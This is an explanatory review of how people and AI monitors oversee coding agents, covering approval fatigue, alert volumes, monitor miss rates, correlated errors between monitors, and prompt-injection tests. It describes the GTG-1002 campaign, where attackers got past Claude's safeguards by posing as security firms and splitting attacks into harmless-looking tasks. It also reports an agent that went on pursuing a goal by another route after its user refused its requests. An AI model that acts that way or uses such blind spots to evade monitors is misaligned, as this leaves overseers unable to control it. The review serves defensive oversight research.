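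People miss dangerous actions partly because approval prompts give them too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a summary of the changes or a plan would. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain anything. To check, the user would have to open the file and read it, then do the same for the next prompt a few seconds later.

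*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from this that a system can become less safe by asking more often, because every question about a routine action uses up attention that the user may need for a dangerous one. The safest number of questions is therefore lower than the maximum. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

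Longer-term habits are harder to study because the agents change along with the people. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

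Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would find less to criticise. The researchers did not measure code quality directly and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and the date should have mattered more if better agents were the only cause.

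### How developers oversee agents in practice

Interviews help explain what people do instead of reading every command. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who had experience with coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Passi is also an author of the two papers discussed earlier. The study gives useful descriptions of working habits, but it can't show how common they are.

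The developers did much of their oversight before the agent began. They restricted what it could access, planned the work with it and divided large jobs into small ones. Because small tasks finished quickly, most developers only glanced at the agent's progress or waited for the result. Some also found that correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, and preferred to stop it and start again with better instructions.

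When the developers reviewed finished work, they took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimming the rest. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in the programming language Go after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". The developer had not known Go a month earlier, and so had little basis for spotting a subtle mistake.

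Another developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would later ask in meetings how the code behaved. Having to answer for a decision can evidently make someone check more carefully. That motive was largely missing from Anthropic's experiment, where no colleague would depend on the testers' code.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a larger and more recent study, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked directly about permission prompts. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant approvals defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

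Most respondents said they varied their attention according to the risk, and about 77% reported looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and if it works as described, people should do much better on dangerous commands than on dull ones. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Developers working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers, or they may overestimate how carefully they read. The survey can't show which, because it relies on self-reports.

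Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent from pursuing the same goal either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative. But refusing a particular command doesn't show whether the user objects to the command or to the whole approach, and current prompts give users few ways to say which.

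In the survey, 57.9% of respondents also asked for lasting information or audit logs. However, 42.1% said they sometimes stopped reading the agent's displayed reasoning early or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. A longer log would give these people more to read, so it would need to make the important actions easy to find.

### From a stream of prompts to a single alert

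This evidence makes a strong case against relying on a person to approve every command. The experiment found a very large difference, and the outside studies give no reason to expect people to review hundreds of similar prompts carefully. However, the 13.6% figure may not hold for developers working on their own systems, and the comparison of real sessions has too many gaps to be strong evidence. Where an AI monitor can check routine commands, also asking a person to approve them seems to add little.

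According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's usage data suggests that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Users interrupt when something looks wrong to them, so this form of oversight doesn't depend on reading every prompt.

None of these studies tested a trained security analyst investigating one alert. An analyst opens a case because a check has already found something suspicious. In the invented example earlier, one alert in six was real, whereas only one action in 1,000 was dangerous before the monitor filtered them. Analysts can also look through other records, phone the developer and take time to decide. Investigation is their main job, while developers answer permission prompts in the middle of other work.

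These are reasons to expect better judgment from an analyst, but they don't measure it. Yan's participants also received actions that a model had picked out for them, and they approved almost half of the overreaches, although they had no security training and no means of investigating. An analyst might likewise accept an AI-written summary that describes an incident as harmless. An analyst with twenty minutes for an alert can check that summary against the records, but one with several hundred alerts to clear before a shift ends is in much the same position as the testers after their fiftieth prompt.

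## Can people keep up with the speed and number of alerts?

Whether an analyst has twenty minutes for an alert or only one depends on how many alerts arrive. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous (both invented figures), and an AI monitor checks them all. Suppose also that the monitor has the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. A typical day would look like this:

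| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 4,000 | 995,990 | 999,990 |

If every flag went to a dashboard, people would get about 4,008 alerts a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 200 hours, or an eight-hour shift without breaks for 25 people. Only about one alert in 500 would be real, so the team would spend 25 hours of work for each real one.

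### Why so few of the alerts are real

This monitor is about 200 times more likely to flag a dangerous action than a harmless one. But there are 100,000 harmless actions for every dangerous one, so even a tiny share of them swamps the real detections. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

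With the figures above, that comes to 0.2%, compared with about 17% in the earlier, smaller example, where one action in 1,000 was dangerous.

A monitor that missed nothing would hardly change the workload, because it would produce 10 real alerts among the same 4,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall nearly 500-fold, to about eight in a million. Using only the stricter first stage of Anthropic's check would raise false alarms to about 85,000 a day. People would need 4,250 hours to review them, and the monitor would catch about one more dangerous action.

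### A retry costs less than a person's time

These error rates are acceptable in auto mode because a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry, without taking up anyone's time. Four thousand retries in a million actions slow the agents down a little.

Blocks reach a person only after three in a row or twenty in one session. If false alarms occurred at random, agents would hit the first limit about once in 16 million actions, or roughly once a fortnight in this example. Hitting the second would take about 5,000 actions on average in a single session. Blocks probably reach a person more often than this in practice, since an agent that keeps needing the same harmless command may be refused for the same reason every time, but the number should still be far below 4,000 a day.

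The eight dangerous actions are blocked and the two missed ones go ahead, whether or not anyone reads about them.

This only works where software can refuse an action and let the agent carry on. When an alert concerns a possible intruder, there is no action to retry, so a person or another program has to find out whether the intruder is real.

### How many alerts do real teams get?

Security teams already report workloads of this size, although vendors paid for much of the research. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the company TandemTrace, includes a calculation similar to the one above, in which a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes.

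In a Ponemon Institute survey, the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams, commissioned the survey. The survey's averages are hard to reconcile, because each person would have to investigate about 229 alerts a day, or one every two minutes. Many investigations may be very brief, or a few organisations with enormous numbers of alerts may raise the average.

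*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. The mean was close to 1,000 alerts a day but the median was only about 100, which shows how much large organisations can distort an average. Respondents estimated that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. An organisation that thoroughly investigated 78 of its 100 daily alerts, at 45 minutes each, would need about seven analysts, which is a lot of work but possible for a team. At the same rate, the 4,008 alerts in the invented example would take about 3,000 hours.

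The average organisation in Kohgadai's survey left 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Sixty per cent of respondents said they had ignored or never investigated an alert that later turned out to involve a threat to customer data or business operations. Forty per cent had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. A dashboard can therefore show fewer alerts because the team has stopped checking for some threats.

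Kohgadai works in marketing for Prophet Security, which sells AI for this kind of work. Respondents also estimated these numbers themselves, and the two surveys differ widely on the share of alerts that teams skip (63% and 28%). Many alerts go unread in both surveys, which is believable, but neither is a good basis for a precise figure.

### What happens when analysts work with AI?

Analysts spend much of an investigation looking things up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. When an alert named a suspicious internet address, an analyst checked its reputation with outside services, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, then looked up the machine's name and owner in two more systems. Analysts spent much of a shift copying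 values between browser tabs and waiting, and a small part of the time deciding whether the intrusion was real.

The researchers built an AI agent to do the lookups and draft a report, with screenshots as evidence. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a bad run wasted an investigation but did no other harm. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket.

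These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group and compared times with the agent to analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Analysts could also reuse a report that was wrong. Banstola and colleagues attribute the high rate of reuse largely to how easily analysts could check the evidence, which the agent laid out as an analyst would.

Banstola and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. Singh and colleagues followed 45 analysts who asked language models 3,090 questions over ten months, or only about seven per analyst a month. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical records or improving their writing. Kramer and colleagues tested incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while those that analysts wrote with a model's help could save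 effort and read better.

The strongest design is a randomised trial. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. Another group saw no verdicts and received the emails in random order. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some, for example by labelling a malicious email harmless and attaching a plausible reason. The table gives the share of emails that analysts classified correctly:

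| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 54% | 83% |

The differences in the first and third rows could easily be chance, but the other two are much clearer. A "harmless" verdict made analysts more accurate when it was right and much worse at spotting an attack when it was wrong. People in Skitka's flight simulation also had trouble spotting problems when their automated aid gave no warning.

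Bono also calculated how many malicious emails analysts would find per minute if the agent closed every email it judged harmless and showed them only the rest. If the agent made no mistakes, they would find up to 6.5 times as many as analysts without it. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from analysts not having to read the closed emails.

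Bono concludes that analysts gain little by looking at emails the agent has cleared, since they tend to agree with it. But they still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, which they would have missed if they hadn't looked. With an agent that missed one attack in five, analysts and the agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but groups of about fifty people are too small to rule out a real loss. Analysts might do better than in either arrangement if they checked a sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

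Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the test used only 93 emails, 11 of them malicious. Even so, random assignment makes the productivity result more convincing than the survey answers. In Kohgadai's survey, for example, 72% of teams using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter.

### Can an AI investigator clear the backlog?

An AI agent can also investigate alerts and dismiss false ones before a person sees them. In the *SIR-Bench* (2026) test, one such agent recognised 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%) and dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%). According to the paper, experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The human figures come from general operational data, not from people working on the same cases.

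If an agent with those rates sorted the 4,008 alerts from the invented example, about 1,070 would remain for people to review. Reviewing them would take 54 hours a day instead of 200, still enough to occupy seven people, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the agent would do as well on alerts about coding agents as it did on the benchmark.

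Good results in tests may not carry over to working SOCs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 119 publications and concludes that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation". Many teams also use the tools informally. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 444 people, found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

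### How fast do attackers move?

A short queue of alerts doesn't help if the attacker finishes before anyone opens the alert. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to move to another system after first gaining access. In criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

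Respondents to Kohgadai's survey said an alert waited 55 minutes on average before an analyst picked it up. The average attacker moves to a second machine 29 minutes after first access, so even if the alert appeared at the moment of access, the analyst would pick it up 26 minutes too late. The median wait was 23 minutes, so an analyst at a typical organisation might open the alert in time but not finish a 45-minute investigation.

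The comparison is rough because CrowdStrike's figure comes from intrusions it observed, while the waiting times are estimates from a different group of organisations. An analyst can also isolate a suspicious laptop before finishing an investigation. And people can respond much faster when alerts are rare, as when OpenAI's reviewer started work within three minutes in September.

Some attacks would be too fast even then. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes a case from CrowdStrike's August report in which attackers went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes.

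*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. When one criminal group broke in and handed its access to another, the median time to the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The 22-second figure is easy to misread as the time taken to negotiate a sale, but the first group now often installs the second group's software as part of the original break-in. This pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

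After a minor malware infection, a team used to have several hours before a more dangerous group of attackers arrived, and now it may have none. Kutscher therefore recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent. This makes the queue harder to manage, because alerts a busy team would once have put off now belong near the top.

Many intrusions are slow, however. In Mandiant's investigations, attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. An extra hour spent on an alert matters little when the intruder has been there for four months. Noticing the intruder at all is harder, and in almost half of the cases the organisation first learned of the problem from someone outside. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, so organisations that kept their logs for the usual 90 days had no record of how those attacks began.

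### How much did people direct the GTG-1002 attacks?

Some attackers who use AI have also kept people in the loop. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to break into a handful of them. The attackers told the model they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

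Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and had to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an attack for it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In a separate summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

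These estimates leave out much of the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the software around Claude was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. People also had to check Claude's findings, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Klein thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The attackers mostly kept office hours and did not work weekends.

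Outside experts questioned Anthropic's account of the attacks. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could look for, and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company with disclosing the attacks but said nobody outside it could tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had intervened. Dan Tentler, founder of the Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the model than other users, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

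Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately with other companies and research labs. These critics mainly object to the 80–90% figure, which Anthropic inferred from the speed and pattern of requests without publishing the calculation. None of them showed that the attacks didn't happen. Anthropic also sells the model, and its report recommends using AI for defence.

If the account is broadly right, the attackers gained a lot of speed without giving up control. They reviewed a few important decisions and left the rest to software, which at its peak made several requests a second. Waiting for approval would have slowed them down and given defenders some time. But defenders can't count on such pauses, since agents ran the whole Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 took ten days, during which it worked out the extent of the campaign and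 banned accounts as it found them.

### When the automatic response causes the damage

Software can lock an account or disconnect a machine within seconds, but a mistaken response does damage just as quickly. In April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that misidentified an essential Windows XP file as a virus. The software quarantined the file, and computers in many organisations, including hospitals, kept restarting or lost their network connection.

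In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This case is less direct because the software wasn't responding to an alert, but it shows how far a mistake can spread when defensive software has deep access to millions of machines and updates itself automatically. Neither outage involved a language model deciding what to do.

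The calculation at the start of this section also applies to automatic responses. With about 480 false alarms for every real detection, an automatic response is worthwhile only if stopping one attack prevents more harm than 480 mistaken responses cause. Blocking a single command easily meets that condition, because each mistake only requires a retry. If each mistake locked an employee out for an hour, employees would lose 480 hours of work for every attack stopped. It would be absurd to disconnect a hospital's patient records by mistake 480 times to stop one attack.

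Investigating an alert before responding makes mistakes less likely, but not always by enough. The agent in *SIR-Bench* wrongly treated 85 of 319 false alarms as attacks. It did worse on alerts about password guessing, dismissing only 61% of the false alarms, though it recognised 99.3% of the attacks. These false alarms might come from an employee who has forgotten a password or a program that still uses an old one. If software locked the account each time, an attacker could also lock people out deliberately by entering wrong passwords.

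Most teams seem cautious about letting AI respond to alerts on its own. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 44% let the AI recommend a response that a person then carries out, and 13% let it only sort alerts. Another 30% allow low-risk automatic responses, and 13% also allow medium-risk ones. Nobody gave it full autonomy. So in more than half of these teams, the response can't be faster than the person who carries it out.

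### Which decisions are too fast for people?

People can't keep up with approving agents' commands because there are so many of them. Speed isn't really the problem, because the organisation can make an agent wait. Attackers do impose a time limit when they are using an account to steal data or when malware is about to spread. In those cases, software has to take the first step if the attack may be over in five minutes, and probably also if it will take 29 minutes.

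That step can be small and easy to undo. Software might end a login session or disconnect one laptop, giving an analyst time to investigate and decide whether to restore access. A mistake then inconveniences one person, but the analyst's response time still matters because that person stays locked out until the analyst restores access.

Decisions are hard when waiting and acting could both do serious damage, such as when an attack is spreading towards a factory's control system. In 27 seconds, nobody can weigh up the consequences of shutting down a factory. But people can decide beforehand which machines software may disconnect and under what conditions, and can ask the factory's engineers what disconnecting them would do. Yaich and colleagues similarly consider carrying out a security action a good candidate for automation, but say that choosing a response takes slow, careful thought and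 that a crisis involves people from outside the security team.

Once the immediate danger is over, speed matters less. Analysts can take hours to work out how an intruder got in, and a team may spend days looking for one that raised no alert. In Kohgadai's survey, 38% of respondents said that such a search had found malicious activity their detection tools had missed. The 38% included 8% of the teams that said they never searched, so some respondents must have answered carelessly. But espionage cases last a median of 122 days, so even a monthly search could find an intruder much sooner.

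## What does an AI monitor miss, and can a second one make up for it?

People can search for intruders that raised no alert. Harmful actions that an AI monitor misses need a similar search, because the dashboard doesn't flag them. A second AI monitor could do that search, but how much it would catch depends on why the first monitor missed those actions and whether the second would miss them for the same reason.

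### Permission the monitor can't see

Auto mode let through 17% of real overreaches in March, mostly because it misread what the user had agreed to. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately tests how well monitors judge permission. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the action the same, such as a refund, and changes only the evidence about permission. In one version the agent has an active delegation that covers the refund, and in another somebody has revoked it. A monitor that approves or blocks every refund gets half the cases wrong.

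Two of the eight monitors tested made no mistakes on 160 cases. Qwen3Guard, a model built to recognise harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because a forbidden refund doesn't look like harmful content.

The perfect scores suggest that a capable model can apply permissions correctly when they are written down where it can read them. Real requests are probably harder to judge than these tidy scenarios, which Jing and colleagues drafted with AI help. A request such as "Clean up the PR" doesn't specify which actions are allowed, so the monitor has to guess, and a second monitor reading the same request would have to guess too.

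### Effects the monitor can't see

A monitor may correctly identify what the user wants and still fail to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up steps a project's files define. The command looks the same in a project where it deletes temporary files as in one where it deletes the source code.

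Researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a file. With auto mode checking the agent's commands, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced auto mode's monitor with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed-off container and records what changes. An AI approver reads that record, and if it rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm. Both tests used the same agent and the same approving model.

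A stricter monitor would not have solved the problem. In a separate test, Caper's approver read the whole conversation but had no record of the command's effects. It blocked 61.8% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, yet 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the record, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

These results probably overstate the difference in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues designed the tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command, and they ran auto mode's monitor on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's own model. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as an email or a payment, so it has to block network access during the trial run.

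Some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, never reach auto mode's monitor. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the user's permission unclear. According to a summary of the study, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, and every unsafe one went through.

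### Hostile text, and what outside testers found

Prompt injection can mislead the agent, the monitor or both. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, each run 10 times. A successful attack would have done something like leak sensitive data or steal login details. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| System | No AI monitor | AI monitor on |
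|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But the models also resisted almost every attack without a monitor. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence about how well the monitor works. The Codex reviewer faced more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it prevented about 70% of them.

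The comparison between the two companies needs care, because Anthropic paid for the test and published it when announcing its own product. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test may have put Anthropic at a disadvantage in one respect, because Trajectory Labs developed the attacks on an older Claude model, and they might work better on its successors than on a competitor's model.

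The number of attempts also makes the result look more precise than it is. Ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios in which an attempt would succeed could still be as high as about 5%.

Willison said he wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August, a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks that succeeded against auto mode in three or four of every five runs, but cautioned that the samples were too small to give a general rate.

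Another outside test focused more directly on the monitor. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the monitor mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the monitor, including on attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

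On that held-out set, the improved monitor caught about half the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen is encouraging, but the 7% figure is less useful because it includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the monitor. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say who paid Apollo or how many attacks were used, and it warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

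### Harm spread over several steps or agents

Suppose three agents are each told to free up disk space. Each deletes what looks like a spare copy of the same file, but the third deletes the last copy. A monitor that reads only one agent's session can't detect this. The same problem can arise within one session if a monitor judges each command separately.

None of the tests above gives a miss rate for such cases. Anthropic explains how auto mode checks the work that one agent passes to another, but reports no error rate for those checks. Wu and colleagues say their tests don't cover harm divided among several commands. Jing and colleagues tested only single decisions.

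A second monitor could help here if it read whole sessions or the records of several agents together, but it would probably add little if it only checked the same commands one at a time.

### When a model reviews its own work

The agent and its monitor may run on the same model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just produced the action. Models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct in the original conversation. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed an injected instruction.

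The models were also worse at telling good code from bad when they rated their own code in the same response in which they wrote it. They scored a working change higher than a faulty one 89% of the time, compared with 99% when they rated the changes in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably help.

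Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy. Claude Code's monitor already works from a separate, shortened record, so it should avoid most of this bias. But a new conversation doesn't give the model new knowledge. If the agent runs a harmful command because the model learned something wrong in training, a monitor running on the same model may well approve it.

The bias can also make a monitor look better in tests than it is in use. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when models rated actions produced by people or other models, and many monitor tests use such actions.

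### How much a second monitor catches

Suppose two monitors check every action, and the action runs only if both allow it. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of dangerous actions, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. If *r* is 0, the misses are independent and only the first term remains, so if each monitor misses 10% of cases, 1% get past both. If *r* is 0.5, the second term adds 4.5 percentage points, and 5.5% get past both. The second monitor catches 90% of the first one's misses when *r* is 0, but only 45% when *r* is 0.5.

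By the same calculation with auto mode's rates from March, a second monitor with the same 17% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 with the first would reduce the combined miss rate to about 10%. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous actions among a million, it would stop less than one more dangerous action a day. It could also add as many as 4,000 false alarms, depending on how many the first monitor had already raised.

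A low correlation between two monitors' errors can be misleading when one monitor is much better than the other. In a second test, Jing and colleagues gave several models requests with formal access rules. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly approved 12 of 448 forbidden requests, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrongly approved 261. The correlation between these errors works out to only about 0.11, yet the small model also approved 11 of the 12 requests that Safeguard missed. A more useful measure for a buyer is the share of the first monitor's misses that the second one catches.

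### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. It measured how similar the models' answers were, including the wrong ones, beyond the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

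They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

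Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, that models often make the same mistakes. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accurate models also tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies.

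The pattern holds for some of the newest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The formula above gives a similar result for error rates of 8%. Two such judges would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

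Researchers often express this overlap as a number of effective votes. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, it is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and instructions judged labels for online shopping data. The results are as follows:

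| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

As more judges join, the number of effective votes approaches 1/*r*, about 2.6 for Kohli's panel. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only about 91% of the time.

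Studies disagree about whether a panel is still worth having. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel did about as well as its best member on one set of items and worse on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often outvoted it.

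Instead of having monitors vote, an organisation can let any one of them block an action. One correct monitor is then enough to stop a harmful action, but each monitor also adds its own false alarms. These studies used exam questions, sentence pairs and similar material, and none measured the correlation between monitors watching real agents. A correlation near 0.5 is plausible for two leading models, but an organisation would have to test its own pair.

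### Who monitors the monitor?

If a second monitor checks the first, something should presumably check the second, and the chain has no obvious end. If the monitors' errors were independent, the chain could still be short, because three monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss only 0.1%. Shared blind spots limit the benefit of adding monitors. Suppose every available model misses the same 5.3% of dangerous actions, and each monitor independently misses 5% of the rest. One monitor then misses 10%, two together miss 5.5%, and three miss 5.3%, so adding more would make almost no difference.

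An organisation can instead end the chain of monitors with a different kind of safeguard, such as a sandbox. It can also plant dangerous actions to test whether a monitor catches them, though this only covers the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

People can also check a random sample of the actions a monitor has cleared, but this is a poor way to find rare misses. In the example with a million actions a day, the monitor cleared about 996,000, of which two were dangerous. Someone who checked 1,000 of them at random would have about a one-in-500 chance of finding a dangerous one. Sampling works better when it focuses on the riskiest actions, such as deletions on live systems.

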